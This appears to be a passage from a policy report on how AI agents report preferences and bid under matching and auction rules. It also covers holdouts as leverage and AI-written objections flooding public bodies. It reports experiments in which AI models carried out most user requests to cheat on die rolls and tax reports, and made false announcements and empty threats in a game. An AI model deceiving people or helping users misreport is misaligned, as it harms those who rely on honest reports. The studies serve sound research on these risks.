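|---|---|---|---|
| Random serial dictatorship | Yes | 99–100% | 40–60% |
| Deferred acceptance | Yes | 95% | About 55% |
| Top trading cycles | Yes | Mostly 70–90% with Gemini, usually higher with GPT-5.2 | 56–96% |
| Efficiency-adjusted deferred acceptance | No | 87% | About 70% |
| Boston | No | Far fewer than under the other rules | Misreporting common |

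The comparison with people is best for the two versions of deferred acceptance, because the agents received the instructions and preferences from an earlier experiment with human subjects. The agents were more honest under the standard version, as theory predicts, while people were more honest under the adjusted version, although it isn't strategy-proof. Under top trading cycles, the agents were not clearly more truthful than people.

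Agents that misreported under the Boston rule tended to get better places than they would have if everyone had been honest, sometimes leaving another applicant worse off. This comparison changes everyone's report at once, so it doesn't measure exactly what each lie gained. Under the adjusted version of deferred acceptance, lies often backfired, even when the preferences allowed a lie that would have helped. GPT-5.2 ran without extended reasoning, and a model using it might find more of the lies that help.

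Strategy-proofness alone did not predict which rule would produce more truthful reports. Gemini generally reported more truthfully under the adjusted rule, where lying can help an agent, than under top trading cycles, where it cannot. GPT-5.2 showed the opposite pattern. One likely reason is that top trading cycles is hard to follow, so an agent may not work out that truthful reporting is safe. Truth-telling was about four percentage points lower when the prompt described the places as jobs than when it described them as schools or nurseries, although the rules and preferences were the same. Most of that difference came from GPT-5.2.

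In their notes, some agents named the rule and its best strategy, which the prompt had not mentioned. Their training data probably included textbooks explaining that truthful reporting is the best strategy under deferred acceptance. A council that invented a new rule for compensating neighbours could not rely on agents recognising it. *Do Matching Mechanisms Work with LLM Agents?* suggests publishing explanations of how a rule works and why truthful reporting is in participants' interests, so that models can use them.

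The adjusted rule also raises a problem similar to holdouts, because a priority that blocks someone else without helping its holder is much like a pointless veto. One version of the rule cancels such a priority only if the holder consents, and another cancels it unless the holder objects. The experiment used a third version, which cancels the priority without asking the holder, so the results don't show whether agents would give up a useless priority or demand something in return.

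### The wording of the rule

*Engineering Simplicity* (Zhu, Shah and Parkes, 2026) tested different ways of presenting the same rules to AI agents. Three agents bid in a second-price auction for an item worth between $0 and $49 to each, and four agents ranked four schools under deferred acceptance. The main tests used GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Haiku, Gemini 2.0 Flash and Gemma 3 27B, older models that understand the tasks but still make mistakes. In the auction, all four models bid less on average than the item was worth to them.

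In some auctions, the agents watched a price rise and decided at each step whether to stay in. The last remaining bidder won and paid the price at which the last rival dropped out, so the payment rule was in effect the same. The average underbid fell from $2.67 to about $0.50. An agent in this format only has to notice when the price passes its value, instead of imagining every possible set of rival bids. Splitting the school ranking into yes-or-no questions gave less conclusive results. GPT-4o and Gemini made no mistakes, but Claude got 16 of 194 answers wrong, and these errors are hard to compare with errors in a full ranking.

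Zhu and colleagues also left the format alone and added a few sentences to the prompt:

| Addition to the prompt | Average underbid in the auction | Pairs of schools in the wrong order |
|---|---|---|
| None | $2.67 | 4.2% |
| An outline of the possible outcomes | $1.13 | 1.7% |
| A statement of why honesty is safe | $1.53 | 0.2% |
| A question about what the others will do | $3.04 | 5.1% |
| A question about what the others expect the agent to do | $3.47 | 9.1% |
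| An instruction to be averse to risk | $4.71 | 18.8% |

The statement about safety told bidders that their bid determines whether they win, not what they pay, and told students that a rejection only moves them to their next choice. In the auction, the two helpful additions narrowly missed statistical significance after Zhu and colleagues corrected for the twenty wordings they tested there. Asking students to plan ahead by naming the school they would try after a first rejection also did harm, raising the share of wrongly ordered pairs from 4.2% to 7.8%.

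Both rules are strategy-proof, so these errors were mistakes rather than successful manipulation. Many came from bidding in a way that suits a different auction. GPT-4o planned to bid below its value in 66% of cases when the winner paid their own bid, where underbidding makes sense, and in 68% when the winner paid the second-highest bid, where underbidding can only do harm. An owner's agent with a similar habit would ask for more than its user's minimum even under a payment rule designed to make exaggeration pointless, and some good sales would needlessly fail.

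Reading an agent's explanation would not reliably reveal the problem. The statement about safety improved the bids, but none of the 600 plans that agents wrote after seeing it repeated the point. A prompt to consider the worst case raised the share of plans that discussed it from 2% to 43%, but did not measurably improve the bids.

Newer models make much smaller errors under the ordinary wording. GPT-5, GPT-5 mini, Claude Sonnet 5 and Gemini 2.5 Flash missed their true values by an average of three cents. But when the prompt described the payment as a "price to win" set by the other bids, Claude Sonnet 5's average error rose to $8.70. In many of these cases, it correctly worked out the best strategy for a different auction, in which winners pay their own bids, and so bid two-thirds of its value. Gemini's error rose to $2.24, while the two GPT-5 models were unaffected. A capable agent can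 therefore misreport by a wide margin because an official rephrased an accurate description of the rule.

### When the user wants a false report

None of the prompts in these matching and auction experiments included an instruction to lie. In *Delegation to artificial intelligence can increase dishonest behaviour*, Köbis, Rahwan and colleagues (2025) ran 13 experiments in which the pressure to misreport came from the person giving the instructions. In the first, 597 Americans saw ten die rolls on a screen and earned as many cents for each roll as the number reported. Reporting all ten honestly earned 35 cents, while reporting ten sixes earned 60.

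One group reported the rolls themselves, and 95% were honest. The other groups instructed a simple program. One of these groups wrote a rule for each number, such as "if the roll is 3, report 3", and about 75% asked for honest reports. Another chose a set of examples to train the program on, and about half chose the honest set. The last group set a dial between "maximize accuracy" and "maximize profit", and only about 15% chose full accuracy. A second study let 801 people decide whether to delegate. About half did, and the results were almost the same.

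Köbis and colleagues explain the pattern by saying that people are more comfortable cheating when they don't have to spell out the lie. Somebody who turns a dial towards profit never has to write "report a six when I roll a two". "Get me the best price" is similarly vague, and could lead an agent to bluff for an owner who would be embarrassed to do it in person. The 15% figure probably overstates this danger, because anyone who moved the dial a single notch away from accuracy counted as cheating. People usually instruct personal agents in ordinary language, and when 390 participants did so in a third study, they classed only about a quarter of their own instructions as requests for any cheating. They requested no more cheating from a machine than from a human agent.

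The larger difference was in how often human and AI agents obeyed requests to cheat. In the die-roll task and a second task about tax, human agents carried out only about 25% to 40% of the requests for full cheating, although they earned money by following instructions. AI models carried out about 95% of these requests in the die-roll task and 60% in the tax task, where false reports reduced a payment to the Red Cross. An owner who wants to invent a reason for refusing may therefore get help more easily from an AI agent than from a human representative. The study tested GPT-4, GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Llama 3.3, so the percentages may not hold for current models.

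Köbis and colleagues also tried to stop the cheating with added messages. A general reminder that dishonesty violates fairness did little in the die-roll task, except with GPT-4. An outright ban on misreporting die rolls, placed at the end of the user's own message, worked best. A company that runs a personal agent would find this awkward, since it would need a separate ban for every kind of claim a user might make. Users may not welcome such bans either, since people in a further experiment preferred dishonest agents when they chose one after seeing its past reports.

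More recent work also finds that agents make false statements without being asked to. In *Is Lying an Emergent Behaviour in LLMs?* (2026), agents in a game about a shared environment announced what they would do next. 44% of the announcements turned out to be false when the agents had no permission to lie, and 65% when they did. Some of these may have been changes of plan, but false promises of peace were rare, at 2% or less, and most of the deception was naming the wrong target or threatening an attack that never came. The empty threats resemble Ana's threat to build a fence she doesn't want. *DecepEval* (2026), which compares neutral and tempting versions of 28 professional scenarios, likewise finds that pressure, incentives, opportunity and conflict affect how agents deceive.

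Agents that mostly do what gets them the best result, or what their user asks, would produce both the high rates of honesty under deferred acceptance and the high rates of cheating with dice. An honest ranking was the best way to get a good place under deferred acceptance, but with dice, reporting a six after rolling a two always earned more than reporting the two. So an agent's honesty under one rule, wording or instruction does not guarantee its honesty under another.

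These influences can also conflict, as when a user tells an agent to drive a hard bargain under a rule that rewards only honesty. Similarly, even a very cautious bidder does best to bid their true value in a second-price auction, but telling the agents in the auction to be risk-averse increased their average underbid from $2.67 to $4.71. A strategy-proof rule may therefore fail to produce honest reports if users tell their agents to be tough and the agents obey.

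## Vetoes and mass claims used as leverage before AI agents

The agents in these experiments followed fixed rules for a few rounds at most. Outside the laboratory, people have discovered over years that a right of refusal can be worth money, and the people they refused have responded. This happened in the old Polish parliament, in the government bond market, and in American law, with mass arbitration and objections to class-action settlements.

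### The liberum veto

The Sejm, the parliament of the Polish-Lithuanian Commonwealth, normally met for six weeks every two years. Its deputies aimed for unanimous decisions, but for a long time the majority could usually talk or bully the last few opponents into giving way. In 1652 a Lithuanian deputy, Władysław Siciński, objected to extending the session and left. The speaker accepted the objection, and the session ended without passing any laws. Many historians think Siciński was acting for Janusz Radziwiłł, a magnate who had fallen out with the king.

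The liberum veto, or "free veto", was unusually powerful because the Sejm treated all the laws of a session as one package. A deputy who disliked a single tax could cancel everything the others had agreed. Deputies lost little by using the veto, and magnates or foreign ambassadors who wanted a session to fail would pay them to do it. Only one deputy had to accept. If each of about 170 deputies in the chamber had an independent 1% chance of accepting a bribe, at least one would accept about 82% of the time.

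The ambassador who paid a deputy wanted no deal, unlike an owner who holds out for a better price. Improving the laws would therefore not have won that deputy over.

The practice took decades to spread. In 1669 a deputy broke up a session before its six weeks were over, and in 1688 another did so before the chamber had elected a speaker. Under Augustus III (1733–1763), only one session passed any laws. About a third of the roughly 150 sessions between 1573 and 1763 passed none.

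The nobles could get round the veto by forming a confederation, a sworn league for a particular purpose, because a Sejm that met under a confederation decided by majority. Reformers used a confederated Sejm to pass the constitution of 3 May 1791, which abolished the veto and banned confederations. Russia, which had guaranteed the veto by treaty in 1768, invaded in 1792, and by 1795 Russia, Prussia and Austria had divided the whole country among themselves.

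Many historians doubt that the veto caused this collapse by itself, as schoolbooks often suggest. The Commonwealth also had a small army, little tax income, magnates who ran their own foreign policies and neighbours who wanted it weak. Several of the failed sessions under Augustus III ran out of time after deliberate stalling, without a formal veto. Majority rule also offered little protection against Russian troops. The Sejm that approved the first partition in the 1770s was confederated, so it decided by majority and no patriotic deputy could veto the partition. The veto was probably as much a symptom of the conflict as a cause of it, though it made obstruction very easy.

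### Bondholders who refuse a debt deal

A government that cannot pay its debts usually asks its bondholders to swap their bonds for new ones worth less. Bonds issued under New York law traditionally required the consent of each affected holder to change the payment terms. A holder who refused the swap kept the old bond and could sue for the full amount.

Argentina defaulted on its bonds in 2001. In 2005 and 2010 it offered new bonds worth roughly a third of the original value, and holders of about 93% of the old bonds accepted. A few investment funds, some of which had bought old bonds very cheaply, refused and went to court. At first their refusals were separable, since Argentina could pay everyone else and ignore them. Then a New York judge ruled that Argentina could not pay the holders of the new bonds unless it also paid the funds. The ruling made the funds' refusals nearly blocking,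 and Argentina defaulted again in 2014. It settled in 2016. Yu (2025), in *A General Theory of Holdouts*, puts the cash payment to the holdouts at $4.65 billion and cites an estimate that the dispute cost Argentine companies listed in the United States 30% of their share value.

These refusals were strategic, unlike those of the farmers who turned down 9 for the airfield. The bonds are nearly identical. A fund refuses because it expects the other bondholders to accept, which leaves the government with more money to pay those who refused.

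Yu shows that a strict unanimity rule could help in this situation. Suppose the government offers new bonds worth slightly more than the old ones would be worth if the deal failed, and promises to cancel the swap if even one holder refuses. No holder can then profit from the others' sacrifice, so all of them accept. But nobody believes the promise, because a government with 99% of its creditors on board will not start again over the last 1%. Argentina even passed a law in 2005 that barred it from reopening its offer, then suspended the law in 2009 so it could make a second offer.

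Most governments have tried to limit holdouts with collective action clauses, which let a large majority of bondholders, often 75%, accept new terms on behalf of everyone. Mexico made such clauses common in New York bonds from 2003. The early versions counted votes separately for each series of bonds, so a fund could buy just over a quarter of a small series and block the deal there. Holdouts blocked Greece's 2012 debt swap this way in about half of the series issued under foreign law, and Greece paid them in full. Since 2014, new bonds have usually allowed a single vote across all series. In Argentina's 2020 restructuring, holders of about 94% of the bonds accepted, and the clauses raised the share exchanged to 99%.

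Some studies that Yu reviews find higher borrowing costs for bonds whose terms a majority of holders can rewrite, while others find lower costs. Lenders might charge more for these bonds because default becomes less painful for the borrower. Yu explains the mixed findings by arguing that a small increase in a government's power to punish holdouts can backfire, because it also lets the government gain more from a second round of talks. Holdouts then have more reason to expect one.

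### Thousands of arbitration claims at once

Nearly 80% of Fortune 500 companies require at least some of their customers or workers to take disputes to a private arbitrator instead of a court, according to *Forced Arbitration in the Fortune 500*. Most of these arbitration clauses also ban class actions, in which many people with the same complaint sue together. Each person has to claim alone, which is rarely worth the trouble for $100. To stop courts from rejecting the clauses as unfair, companies agreed to pay the arbitration fees, as Rogers (2024) explains in *Can Batches and Bellwethers Work in Mass Arbitration?* This cost them very little while hardly anyone filed a claim.

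Around 2018, law firms began to recruit claimants through online advertising, advance their filing fees and submit thousands of nearly identical arbitration demands together. Each demand takes capacity to process, and the company's contract required it to pay for that processing. Rogers reports that in one of the earliest campaigns, more than 12,000 demands against Uber generated over $18 million in fees. Less than six months later, Uber announced a settlement of between $146 million and $170 million.

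In 2019, lawyers filed demands with the American Arbitration Association (AAA), the largest arbitration provider, for 6,250 couriers who said that the delivery company DoorDash should have treated them as employees. The fee for each case was $300 for the courier and $1,900 for DoorDash, so the company owed nearly $12 million before an arbitrator had looked at any of the cases. DoorDash refused to pay, and the AAA closed the files. In *Abernathy v. DoorDash* (2020), the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California ordered the company to arbitrate with the 5,010 couriers who had properly documented their agreements, at a cost of about $9.5 million. The judge called it "irony upon irony" that DoorDash, whose own contracts banned class actions, had asked the court to wait for a class settlement elsewhere.

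Lawyers filed more than 75,000 arbitration demands against Amazon for users of its Echo speakers, with tens of millions of dollars in fees. In 2021 the company dropped arbitration and changed its terms to let customers sue, as described in Fox Business' *Amazon faced 75,000 arbitration demands. Now it says*.

Intuit, which makes the tax software TurboTax, faced the largest of these campaigns. About 127,000 customers filed demands in 2019 and 2020, claiming that Intuit had steered them into paying around $100 a year for something they could have had free. In the same court's *Arena v. Intuit*, the company's lawyer complained that the claimants could threaten it with $3,000 in fees over a $100 claim. Consumer Reports cites a judge's estimate of $3,200 per claim, or at least $128 million for the first 40,000 claimants. With fees this high, a claim's merits have little effect on its settlement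 value. Even if a claim were certain to fail, Intuit would save about $2,000 by paying the claimant $1,000 to drop it.

### Were the claims sincere?

Three business groups complain in Chamber, AFSA and AAI's *Comments on Proposed AAA Consumer and Employment Arbitration Rules* (2025) about claimants who may not exist or may not know that a lawyer has filed a claim in their name. Claimants who don't know would be in a similar position to people whose AI agents object without asking them. There is some support for these complaints. In the DoorDash case, the judge turned down 869 couriers because their lawyers had not shown that the contract covered them. Intuit said that the law firm Keller Lenkner had withdrawn roughly 8,300 of the firm's early arbitration demands.

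The consumer group Public Citizen argues in *Mass Arbitration of Individual Claims* that mass arbitration is the predictable result of forcing people to claim one by one, since a company that harms thousands of people should expect thousands of claims. Many of the complaints against Intuit had a real basis. ProPublica's *TurboTax Maker Intuit Faces Tens of Millions in Fees* cites a Treasury investigation which found that over 14 million people paid TurboTax and other firms in 2019 for tax software they could have had free. In the few early arbitrations with a known winner, Intuit won at least nine and customers won five. The awards ranged from $35 to $3,348, while the fees for around 125 cases came to more than $220,000.

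Both sides can be right, because the $3,000 threat helps a sincere claimant with a valid $100 claim just as much as it helps somebody who never used TurboTax. Intuit proposed a class settlement as an alternative, which would have paid about $28 to each customer who filed a claim, but the judge rejected it as inadequate. Intuit eventually settled all the arbitration claims for an amount that its *Q2 Fiscal 2023 Form 10-Q* (2023) describes as "not material". Because Intuit earned $2 billion a year, that amount could still be large.

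### Fees in stages, batches and test cases

In January 2024 the AAA changed when the fees fall due. A process arbitrator now deals first with disputes that don't concern the merits, such as whether claimants met the filing requirements, and lawyers must affirm that the information in each claim is true to the best of their knowledge. The American Arbitration Association's *Consumer Mass Arbitration and Mediation Fee Schedule* (2024) gives these costs for 10,000 consumer claims, if we assume that each takes an arbitrator five hours:

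| Stage | Company pays | Claimants pay |
|---|---|---|
| Filing and access to a process arbitrator | $8,125 | $3,125 |
| Claims continue after the procedural stage | $1.375 million | $775,000 |
| AAA appoints arbitrators | $4.5 million | $500,000 |
| Hearings or final documents scheduled | $6 million | Nothing |
| Arbitrators' pay, at $300 an hour | $15 million | Nothing |

The first payment counts towards the second. The law firm Goodwin (2024) calculates that, under the old rules, a company had to pay $15.375 million before it could contest procedural matters in 10,000 cases. It can now do so for $8,125 plus the process arbitrator's pay, which makes it much cheaper to remove claimants who were never customers.

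The fees for claims that survive this stage have hardly changed. The company's total in the table is about $26.9 million. Under the 2023 fees listed in Fenwick's *AAA Issues Updates to Consumer Mass Arbitration Rules and Fee Schedule*, the same claims would have cost about $30.4 million if arbitrators had decided them on documents alone. So a company that expects most claims to survive still has good reason to settle early.

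Other companies tried to limit how many claims an arbitrator could hear at once. Verizon's contract allowed them only in batches of ten. The claimants' lawyers calculated that, with 2,721 claimants and about seven months per case, some people would wait 156 years. A court found much of the clause unconscionable, meaning too unfair to enforce. Ticketmaster's contract used test cases, also called bellwethers, whose results would bind everyone with a similar claim. Claimants could not demand documents from the company and had about five pages to make their case. A court rejected that arrangement too, and an appeals court agreed in 2024. Batching has spread despite these rulings. According to Public Citizen, more than 40% of the clauses examined in Frankel's *Fighting Mass Arbitration* (2025), a study of companies' responses, include some form of batching.

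Companies did better in 2025. Squire Patton Boggs' *2025 Mass Arbitration Year In Review* describes a case in which one law firm brought over 100,000 identical claims to JAMS, the AAA's main rival, with potential filing fees of more than $12 million. JAMS combined the claims into one arbitration, and a federal appeals court allowed this. Another appeals court held that judges could not use the federal arbitration statute to make the social media company X pay its arbitration fees, because that was for the arbitrators to decide.

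Consumer claims that got past the procedural stage fell from 24,043 in 2024, according to the American Arbitration Association's (AAA) *Mass Arbitration in 2024*, to 3,665 in 2025, according to its *Mass Arbitration in Transition* (2026). This drop doesn't establish that the new rules worked, because both years came after the fee change. Over the same period, employment claims that got past this stage rose from 437 to 33,008, almost all of them in transport, so the overall total increased. The number of separate campaigns changed little, from 92 to 88. Some claims may also have gone elsewhere, since the head of JAMS told Mejdrich (2026), in *JAMS Chief Executive Says Mass Arbitrations On The Rise*, that its own caseload had risen sharply.

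Arbitrators rarely decide whether mass claims have merit. Of the mass consumer cases that closed in 2025 after passing the procedural stage, 72% ended in a settlement and fewer than 1% in an award. About 14% of cases brought by individual consumers ended in an award. Parties reached 96% of the mass-case settlements before the AAA appointed an arbitrator to decide the merits, an appointment that costs the company at least $450 more per claim. The AAA suggests that some parties settle to avoid this expense, but that the process arbitrator's rulings may also help them agree.

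### Objectors who sold their appeals

Class actions also attracted holdouts. An American court must approve any class action settlement, and class members may object, for example because the lawyers are taking too much. If the judge approves the deal anyway, an objector can appeal. Even a hopeless appeal can delay payment to everyone for a year or more.

Suppose a $50 million settlement gives the class's lawyers $12.5 million. If money is worth 5% a year to them, an appeal that delays payment by a year costs them $625,000. An objector who has paid a filing fee of about $500 can offer to withdraw the appeal for $100,000, and the lawyers save money by accepting. The other class members get nothing from this bargain, even if the objection was sound. Some lawyers made a regular business of it, and judges came to call the practice "objector blackmail". In one case about joint supplements, three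 objectors dropped their appeals for a total of $130,000, and a federal appeals court ruled in 2020 that they had to give up the money.

Lawyers had already found a partial defense. Some settlements included a "quick-pay" clause, which let the lawyers collect their fees at once, even during an appeal, but required them to return the money if the appeal succeeded. The class still had to wait for the appeal to end.

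Since December 2018, a federal rule has required court approval, after a hearing, for any payment in exchange for dropping an objection or appeal against a class-action settlement. Objectors must also give specific grounds and say whether they object for themselves, for part of the class or for all of it. They can still object and appeal, and a judge can still approve payment to someone whose objection improved the settlement. Payments before the rule were usually confidential, so it is hard to tell how common they were or how far the rule has reduced them. The rule should at least discourage people who object only to be paid to withdraw, since few would want to explain that to a judge.

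### How use spread and who could stop it

In all four cases, using the right as leverage became common once specialists could profit from it. Ordinary deputies, bondholders and customers had held the same rights for years but seldom used them this way. Ambassadors, investment funds and law firms had the money and knowledge to do so. In mass arbitration, law firms also reduced the individual's effort to filling in an online form. A personal agent could make such organisers unnecessary for small claims.

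The expense and risk of refusing affected who took part. The funds that sued Argentina waited years for their money and might have lost, so few investors copied them. A bribed deputy or a paid objector risked almost nothing. Mass arbitration cost each individual almost nothing, but the law firm had to advance millions of dollars in filing fees. The AAA's staged fees still provide some restraint, because the claimants in the example must pay $775,000 to continue after the procedural stage.

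Poland's constitution abolished the veto. Under collective action clauses, a bondholder's refusal counts only if enough other bondholders join in, and JAMS did something similar by combining 100,000 claims. The AAA mainly charged for each further step. The class-action rule left people free to object but gave courts control over payments for dropping an objection. This approach interferes least with sincere objectors, who were not seeking money to withdraw. It would do little about mass arbitration, where claimants with good cases also want to be paid.

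How quickly a remedy arrived depended largely on who had to agree to it. Deputies could have vetoed the abolition of the veto, so reformers needed a confederated Sejm to pass it, 139 years after Siciński walked out. Existing bondholders could refuse a collective action clause, so governments mostly had to wait until they issued new bonds to add one. Companies could rewrite their arbitration clauses within months because customers had no real say, but when Verizon and Ticketmaster wrote rules for claims against themselves, the courts threw those rules out as unfair.

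## AI-written objections, complaints and appeals to public bodies

Mass arbitration depended on law firms that recruited claimants and advanced their fees. Most of the surges of paperwork that public bodies now face have no such organiser, because anyone can ask a chatbot to write a letter. Deborah Evans, who heads an association of council lawyers, says that complaints to British councils used to be about two pages long and that most are now around ten times that. The longest she knows of is 200 pages. A caseworker for a Labour MP estimates that AI is involved in half the emails her office receives. Media Drum World's *AI clog* (2026) repeats both accounts from interviews in the Guardian. Both are impressions, and people who deal with such letters all day may remember the worst ones best.

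### Eighty-four surges

Schmitz and colleagues looked for agentic flooding more systematically. They drew up a list of 2,288 government services in 12 countries, including courts, tax offices and public consultations. A language model suggested the services and searched the web for evidence, and a human reviewer decided which cases to keep. Each case had to meet three criteria:

1. There is a specific, plausible way in which AI makes the service cheaper to use, such as by writing a complaint that people can submit online.
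2. Official statements or another good source show that demand changed in a way that fits this explanation. Rising numbers alone are not enough.
3. A government body or a reputable outside source attributes the change to AI.

Only 84 cases in 11 jurisdictions met all three criteria, and the third excluded the most cases. In 58 of the 84 cases (69%), officials said that AI was involved, while in the other 26 only outsiders such as journalists said so. Courts and other legal services made up the largest group, with 19 cases.

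Submissions became more complex in 90% of the cases, more numerous in 60%, and both in half. In 87%, the main cause was easily produced, legally fluent text. Some German social courts, which hear disputes over benefits, largely blame AI for a 55% rise in their caseload in 2025. Some of the letters they received ran to more than 4,000 pages.

Length may dominate partly because officials can see it. A rambling letter that cites foreign case law is easy to recognise as a chatbot's work, but a short online form looks the same whether a person or an agent filled it in. Schmitz and colleagues therefore suspect that officials blame AI less often when only the number of requests rises. The dataset might therefore miss personal agents that file many short forms.

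The 84 cases do not show that AI caused the surges, and Schmitz and colleagues do not claim that they do. Some of the increases began before ChatGPT appeared in late 2022, and only 25 cases include figures for demand over several years. Dividing 84 by 2,288 would not show how common flooding is, because Schmitz and colleagues searched only for positive cases and missed any surge that nobody had publicly linked to AI. Officials in many countries attribute the surges to AI, and they are unlikely to have all made the same mistake independently. However, their views may not be entirely independent, since they read similar news, and an office with a backlog may prefer to blame chatbots rather than its own management.

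The strain has been moderate so far. Staff are overworked and some offices have asked for more money, but Schmitz and colleagues consider this modest compared with past mass comment campaigns. The more serious cases include the German social courts, civil claims in Britain and South Korea, and Dutch objections to the property valuations used for tax. In these areas a successful claim brings money or obliges officials to act, and until recently the difficulty of the paperwork was the main limit on the number of claims.

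### Buying an objection in England

Objecting to a planning application in England has become cheaper. A planning consultant can cost thousands of pounds, but residents can now use online services instead. Objector, launched at the end of 2025, reads an application and ranks the possible grounds for opposing it. If it finds valid grounds, the resident can pay £45 for a set of letters, reports, videos and speeches, according to Pinsent Masons' *Planning system ‘must keep pace’ with increased AI use in objections*. A rival, PlanningObjection.com, charges £99 for a letter, according to The Negotiator's *‘Supercharged’ AI-created nimbyism to jam planning*.

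Hannah George, who co-founded Objector, argues that the service gives residents some of the help that developers have always been able to buy. Guildford Society's *Planning --- The War of the AI Tools?* adds that Objector screens applications for free, discourages people from mass-producing letters with ordinary chatbots, and offers a £249 crowdfunded option for larger schemes. The screening could spare councils some hopeless objections. However, the company has a financial incentive to find grounds for objection, because it earns its £45 only when it does.

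Other residents use a general chatbot and pay little or nothing. Longwall's *How AI is slowing down the planning system*, a newsletter article sympathetic to developers, describes a resident who sent more than 500 emails about an application in the Midlands, all apparently AI-generated, including a 160-page critique of a 35-page transport statement. In the largest reported campaign, AI helped to produce at least 1,588 objections to one application in Manchester in 2025, according to Peters. Peters describes the campaign as confirmed but does not say who organised it or how many residents took part.

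Even 1,588 objections do not oblige an English council to refuse a planning application, because it has to decide on "material planning considerations", meaning reasons that concern the use of land in the public interest. The Local Government and Social Care Ombudsman's *Manchester City Council (25 011 384)* restates this rule in rejecting a complaint. Traffic and design count, but a fall in the value of the neighbours' houses does not. If all 1,588 letters make the same three points, the planning officer has no more to weigh than if one letter had made them all. A developer can also appeal against a refusal to the Planning Inspectorate, a national body.

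The number of letters can still affect what happens. An officer who spent only five minutes on each of the Manchester objections would need 132 hours, or more than three working weeks. Elected councillors decide some applications and may give more weight to the number of objections than officers do. Duck (2026), in *What impact is AI having on planning systems?*, warns developers' advisers that a large number of objections can influence a committee even when the arguments are weak or repetitive.

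The Woodland Trust's *Write an objection* advises supporters that many unique letters, however brief, usually carry more weight than a template or a petition. Differently worded letters used to be decent evidence that many people had each taken the time to write. A chatbot can now reword the same letter more than a thousand times, so a council that gives extra weight to original wording will increasingly favour the people who use chatbots most.

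### Neighbours who did not exist

Some letters don't come from real people. When the police asked Westminster City Council to review the licence of Heaven, an LGBT nightclub in London, the council received many emails complaining about the club from supposed local residents. Kolvin, Heaven's barrister, recalls that the emails were variations on one another and plainly written by AI. A petition against the club had more than 2,000 signatures, including 144 from Ryans and 128 from Zoes.

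Kolvin complains that the council would not investigate and accepted everything as evidence. The club's owner therefore had to show that the neighbours were invented while also defending the business against the police. The councillors who heard the case eventually disregarded the false letters. On 16 April 2026, a local businessman admitted in court that he was responsible for two of the emails. According to 11KBW's *Heaven nightclub*, his is the first known conviction for a false statement under the Licensing Act 2003.

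Murray reports in *Councils need to prepare for objection letters from neighbours that don't exist* that the sentence was a 12-month conditional discharge, which carries no further punishment unless the offender commits another crime in that time, plus payments of £85 and £26. (Murray calls the emails planning objections, but they concerned the club's licence.) The £111 total is little more than the price of one letter from PlanningObjection.com. A criminal record may deter a businessman more than the money, but only if somebody traces the emails.

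Fake responses can also outnumber real ones in a national consultation. In October 2023 the British government asked for views on restricting tobacco and vaping, and received 118,756 responses. IBTimes UK's *AI Bots Made Up 76% Of Responses* describes research which found that machines had generated 90,835 of them. All but two of these gave the same answer, opposing restrictions on disposable vapes. Officials discarded them after noticing that they came in rapid succession from a few internet addresses and repeated the same wording. Of the remaining responses, 79.6% supported restrictions. With the fakes included, the figure would have been about 19%. The researchers could not establish who was responsible.

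Both frauds were clumsy, and better ones may have gone unnoticed. Personal agents pose a different problem from invented people. Checking that each sender exists would have stopped the false residents of Westminster, but it would not stop an agent that objects on behalf of a real resident.

### Where extra submissions do harm

A rise in submissions may be good or bad depending on who gains from them. mySociety's *Responding to AI-driven demand on public systems*, by a British civic technology charity, divides people's dealings with public bodies into three types:

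| Type | Example | Effect of one more submission |
|---|---|---|
| Private benefit | Claiming a state benefit | The claimant gains, and the public body pays |
| Collective benefit | Reporting a pothole | Other people gain too |
| Zero-sum | Fighting over a planning application | One side gains what the other loses |

Requests for collective benefits cause the least trouble because meeting one request can remove the need for others. Once the council fills a pothole, nobody else needs to report it. A surge in claims for state benefits costs more, but if the claimants are eligible, much of that cost is money they were already legally entitled to. The government then has to fund the claims or openly decide whom to leave out.

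Some private benefits, such as research grants, are competitive, and better-written applications do not increase the number available. The British Academy chooses partly by lottery among applications that score above a certain mark. Polishing an application that is already above that mark does not improve its chances, so a lottery removes some of the reason to use AI to produce ever longer applications.

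In a zero-sum dispute, both sides have a reason to escalate. Suppose objectors and a developer each send the council 10 pages. If AI lets each side send 100, neither gains an advantage, but the planning officer has 200 pages to read instead of 20. mySociety considers planning disputes zero-sum and would like to replace the contest with a procedure for finding out what everyone can accept.

Planning only partly fits the description. A resident who points out that a lane floods every winter may improve the scheme for everyone, including the people who will live there. Making a block one storey lower may satisfy the neighbours and still leave the developer a profit. But a tenth letter about the flooded lane only adds to the number of objections. Extra objections therefore do the most harm where officials or councillors judge how strongly people feel by counting objections, a practice mySociety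 treats as a warning sign.

### Little sign of bargaining for payment

No published account of these English cases seems to describe a resident who objected in order to be paid for withdrawing. In most of the cases Schmitz and colleagues collected, ordinary people appeared to be acting in good faith. A few acted dishonestly for personal gain, such as Brazilians who applied for disability benefit with AI-generated medical certificates, which is fraud rather than holding out for payment.

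The letters also suggest that the people sending them are sincere. Jim Moore, an employee relations specialist quoted by Media Drum World, says that AI-written grievances to employers exaggerate minor incidents and often omit what the employee wants. Someone complaining to extract a payment would be unlikely to leave out the demand.

Objectors may not bargain partly because withdrawing a single planning objection is worth little to a developer. If the Manchester developer had paid one objector to withdraw, 1,587 objections would have remained, and the council could still have considered any good points in the withdrawn letter. The objectors who sold their appeals in American class actions had much more leverage, because a single appeal could delay the money for everyone. A resident who threatened a long court challenge to a planning permission would have similar leverage.

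Employment disputes come closer to meeting the conditions for bargaining. A technology company founder told the Guardian that an employee dismissed for poor performance was challenging the decision at a tribunal. The founder insists that the dismissal was fair but expects to spend about £30,000 on lawyers by the hearing. If the employee offered to drop the claim for £10,000, the company would save about £20,000 by accepting, however weak the claim was. Intuit faced the same calculation over arbitration fees. New tribunal claims by individuals reached 14,000 between April and June 2026, 28% more than a year earlier. The figures do not record how many of these claims AI helped to write, or how many claimants mainly wanted a settlement.

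Companies filed the Dutch valuation objections on behalf of property owners and collected fees for doing so. A reform later stopped the fees for certain types of request. As in mass arbitration, specialists profited from a right that individuals seldom used.

The lack of reported bargaining is only moderate evidence that bargaining is rare. A developer who pays a neighbour to withdraw an objection has no reason to tell the council. Schmitz and colleagues searched for strain on public services, which a private payment might not cause. But developers and their advisers are among those complaining about AI objections, and they would have good reason to mention demands for money.

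There is better evidence that AI changes what sincere people say. Longwall describes a resident who opposed a 160-home scheme and accidentally sent the council an entire conversation with ChatGPT. After the first draft, the resident asked whether there was anything else to add, and ChatGPT suggested flood risk, heritage, community identity and the combined impact of several developments. The resident had apparently not been worried about any of these before.

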